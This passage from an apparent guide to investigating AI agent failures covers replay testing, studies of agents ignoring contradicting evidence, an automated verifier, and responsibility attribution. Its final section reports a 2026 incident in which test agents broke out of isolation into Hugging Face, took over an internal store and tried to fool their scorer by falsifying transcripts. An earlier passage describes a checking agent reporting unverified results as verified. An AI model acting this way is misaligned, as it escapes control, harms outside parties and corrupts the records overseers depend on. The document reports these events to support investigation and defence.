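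Testing every item in a 30-item context this way takes 30 × 20 = 600 replays, plus 20 with nothing changed. Most investigators will therefore test only the items that looked suspicious during the walk back, and may miss a document, such as the insurer's payout memo, that influenced the decision without leaving any of its words in the output.

### What replay can't settle

A replay shows what the current system does with the saved input. If the provider has retired the model, a replay with its successor tests the successor. A provider may also change how it runs a model without changing the model's name. In the unchanged replays, 18 of 20 offers were wrong, which suggests that the system still behaves much as it did. If none had been wrong, the investigator couldn't have told whether the original error was a rare accident or the model had changed.

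Changed sources are a problem when the agent runs a search during a replay that it didn't run originally. For example, without the old clause, the agent might search for "valve price amendment". The harness has no recorded result for that search, and a live search would return today's contracts. It's safest to stop the replay there and count it as undetermined. Replaying only the final model call avoids the problem, but can't show how the clause affected the agent's earlier searches.

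Replays can also miss a real cause. If the old clause and the order confirmation both give 4%, the agent may make the same offer when either one is missing. Removing one document at a time would then suggest that neither affected the offer, and only removing both would reveal their effect.

Even a clear result can only make it very likely that the clause led to the original offer. It can't prove what happened in that one run, because it measures a rate across runs. It also doesn't show who was at fault, because an agent that relies on a contract clause is doing what its operator wanted.

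### Evidence that agents ignored

An investigation should also look for information in the trace that could have prevented the failure. Wang, Wen and colleagues did this for 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In 68 of those runs (72%), the trace contained information that contradicted the error before the failure.

| What happened to the contradicting evidence | Runs |
|---|---|
| It was in an agent's input, but no agent mentioned it | 41 |
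| An agent acknowledged it and carried on | 19 |
| An agent acted on it | 7 |
| No agent saw it | 1 |

Together, the 41 and 19 runs make up 88% of the 68 runs. In one case, a checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

An agent or tool flagged something wrong in 29 runs, and some response followed in 34, usually a new plan or another attempt, but none fully removed the error. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the problem came back in another form. Restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 runs.

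These figures are weak in one respect because a language model, Claude, annotated every run, with no human check of its judgements beyond the comparison with the older labels. Claude's labels were within one step of the older ones in 59% of runs. Claude also had the information that each run had failed, which makes a warning sign easier to spot than it would have been during the run.

The sample also contains only failed runs. An agent that notices a contradiction and corrects itself will often succeed, which keeps its run out of the sample, so the 88% is a poor guide to how often agents ignore contradictions in general. It's still useful to investigators because they read failed runs, and in most of those it's worth searching for evidence the agent had but didn't use.

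The annotator also judged which controls could have caught each error. An independent judge reading the unused evidence could have caught the error in 74% of runs, the highest share of any control. A rule against storing any claim without a source was the most direct remedy in 20 runs, more than any other control, mostly because it would have blocked invented facts. Nobody reran the agents with these controls, so it isn't known whether they would work.

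### Automated investigation

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Sauron that comes close to such a judge. It receives the user's request, the agent's reply, the trace, the final state of files and databases, and a list of criteria the work had to meet. In one example, the saved total for Amazon purchases in a household budget report has to match the account data.

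1. A small model groups the criteria that probably need the same evidence.
2. An investigating model searches the trace and the final state, and reads only short extracts.
3. It proposes claims, each with a locator. In the example, it claims that the report gives $1,147 and that the account data gave $1,832.48.
4. Separate software opens each locator. It compares exact values mechanically and sends claims that need interpretation to another model, which sees only the claim and the cited content.
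5. The investigating model proposes a verdict, and the system accepts it only if the verified claims support it. A receipt lists the evidence used.

The researchers planted faults in 637 copies of an agent's runs and paired each with a clean copy. Sauron detected 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean copies. Two rival checkers that received the full trace detected 74% and 84%, with false alarms on 7% and 13%, so access to the trace wasn't enough by itself. These two checkers did especially badly when the agent's claims conflicted with the final state.

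Sauron had an F1 score of 0.96 for finding unmet criteria, measured on 2,586 criteria that people had judged, and cost about $3 per run. The researchers read all 65 disagreements with the human labels. All but three were about how to interpret the criterion, not what the evidence showed.

Sauron had more trouble finding real errors than planted ones. In 117 question-answering traces with errors that people had marked, it located 73% of the marked places on average, but got both the place and the error type right for only 44%. In 31 coding traces, these figures were 43% and 10%. The planted faults and the human-judged criteria also came from a single agent that did personal-assistant tasks.

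An operator could use such a system to prepare a case for a human investigator, who can open the receipts. The system checks only the criteria somebody has written, so it would probably pass the valve offer unless the list included "the clause was in force on the day". If it runs out of budget, it marks the remaining criteria as unmet. That suits a test, but in an investigation the operator should change the label to "undecided", because a missing answer could otherwise look like proof of a fault.

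### Dividing the responsibility

Finding the first wrong step doesn't determine who has to answer for it. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, propose to calculate this from the records. They define a party's causal contribution to a harm as:

contribution = probability of the harm in the run − probability of the harm without the party's relevant decisions

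In the valve replays, for example, suppose the manufacturer's contracts team left the old clause in the store. The contracts team's contribution would be 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. Suppose also that the software team built the search without a version check, and that the wrong price appears in 2 of 20 further replays with that check added. The software team's contribution would be 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80.

A party's share of the responsibility is proportional to its contribution if it could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and zero otherwise. Hu and colleagues judge foresight by what a reasonably informed person in that role should have expected, so a team can't avoid responsibility by keeping poor documentation. The remaining responsibility goes to institutions that could have closed the gap, for instance through standards or monitoring, so that all the shares add up to 1.

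The proposal depends on several assumptions:

- Somebody can say what the run would have looked like without a party's decisions. This is fairly clear for a document and much less so for the company that trained the model.
- Every component belongs to a known party.
- Foresight is a yes-or-no matter, although people will often disagree about it.
- People agree in advance on how much weight to give to different kinds of responsibility, such as legal and moral.

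The formula also doesn't determine a single result. The two contributions add up to 1.65, so they can't be used directly as shares. If institutions bear nothing, the contracts team gets 0.85 ÷ 1.65, or about 52%, and the software team gets 48%. If institutions bear half, the teams get 26% and 24%. Both answers satisfy the rules, because the institutional share is defined as whatever remains. And if two teams had each left a copy of the old clause in the store, removing either copy alone might change nothing, and both teams would then have a contribution of about zero.

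Hu and colleagues call the contribution a theoretical anchor that nobody can observe directly. In preliminary experiments on four benchmarks, they trained monitors that were clearly better than chance at recognising failing runs early. The monitors are useful for stopping a run, but they don't measure anyone's contribution to the failure. In the web-browsing example, a monitor flagged a badly matched search query, and the researchers then assigned it to the developer of the search skill on their own judgement, without a replay.

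They expect people to dispute the weights, but argue that writing them down at least exposes the disagreement. That seems right, and exposing disagreement may be the best use of the method. The replay figures can support an argument about responsibility, but a precise percentage would make a human judgment look like a measurement.

### The Hugging Face incident

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents should have been isolated from the internet and from each other. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August, shows that staff had relevant records well before the break-in.

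| Date | Record | Who read it and what followed |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Alert from a security monitoring tool | Responders linked it to the hacking test and found that agents were using an internal software store as a message board. On-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop |
| 5 July | Alert after that store had failed | Responders found that agents had taken control of it, shut it down and kept its files. Tests resumed on 7 July |
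| 16 July | Hugging Face's public notice of a break-in | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
| 19 July | Alert about unusual account activity | Staff investigated, with no sign yet of a link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | Files from an outside account the agents had used | Staff found Hugging Face credentials and contacted the company |

Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response, and its investigators had found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. A shared identifier in the two companies' logs then linked their records, which neither the alerts nor the public notice had done.

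People at OpenAI had already seen warning signs, so missing data doesn't explain the delay. The responders of 27 June knew about the message board, but according to OpenAI, its incident response leaders still didn't know about it after the second alert. An internal team had also seen forbidden internet access and message-board activity in late May. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. An operator can reduce the risk of similar delays by attaching every alert to the same case file, so that whoever handles the second alert has to read the first.

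OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July. On 29 July, it updated the announcement to name the security firm CrowdStrike as an adviser and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, as outside assessors (OpenAI, 2026). The assessors' three investigators spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August, and describe their work in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning.

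The team of three could not read all that, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, and used roughly $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. They first thought "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, was a stage of the agents' project. On their third visit, they learned that it was an agent's name.

The transcripts changed the account of the agents' motives. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. A log of network connections couldn't have settled this. But the conclusion relies partly on what the agents wrote about their own reasons, which is a declared record.

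Agents also falsified parts of some transcripts. They had researched ways to do this because they believed the scorer would read the transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents had made it look in places as if they had run a different command. All the falsification the investigators saw was small in scale. A hash chain wouldn't have revealed it, because the agents falsified the entries before anyone could store them. An investigator could compare the entries with a record the agent can't alter, such as one made by the operating system of the machine that runs the tools.

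Wijk and colleagues worked from data that left out a small part of the agents' communication and activity, and they had to reconstruct some of the times. When the two reports came out, they didn't know why so many agents had stopped early on 12 July. They hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication or checked its claims, and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems was outside their remit. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text and limited them to thirty direct quotations of the agents' reasoning. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so.

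The records also don't show why the models behaved this way. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine whether specific training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.
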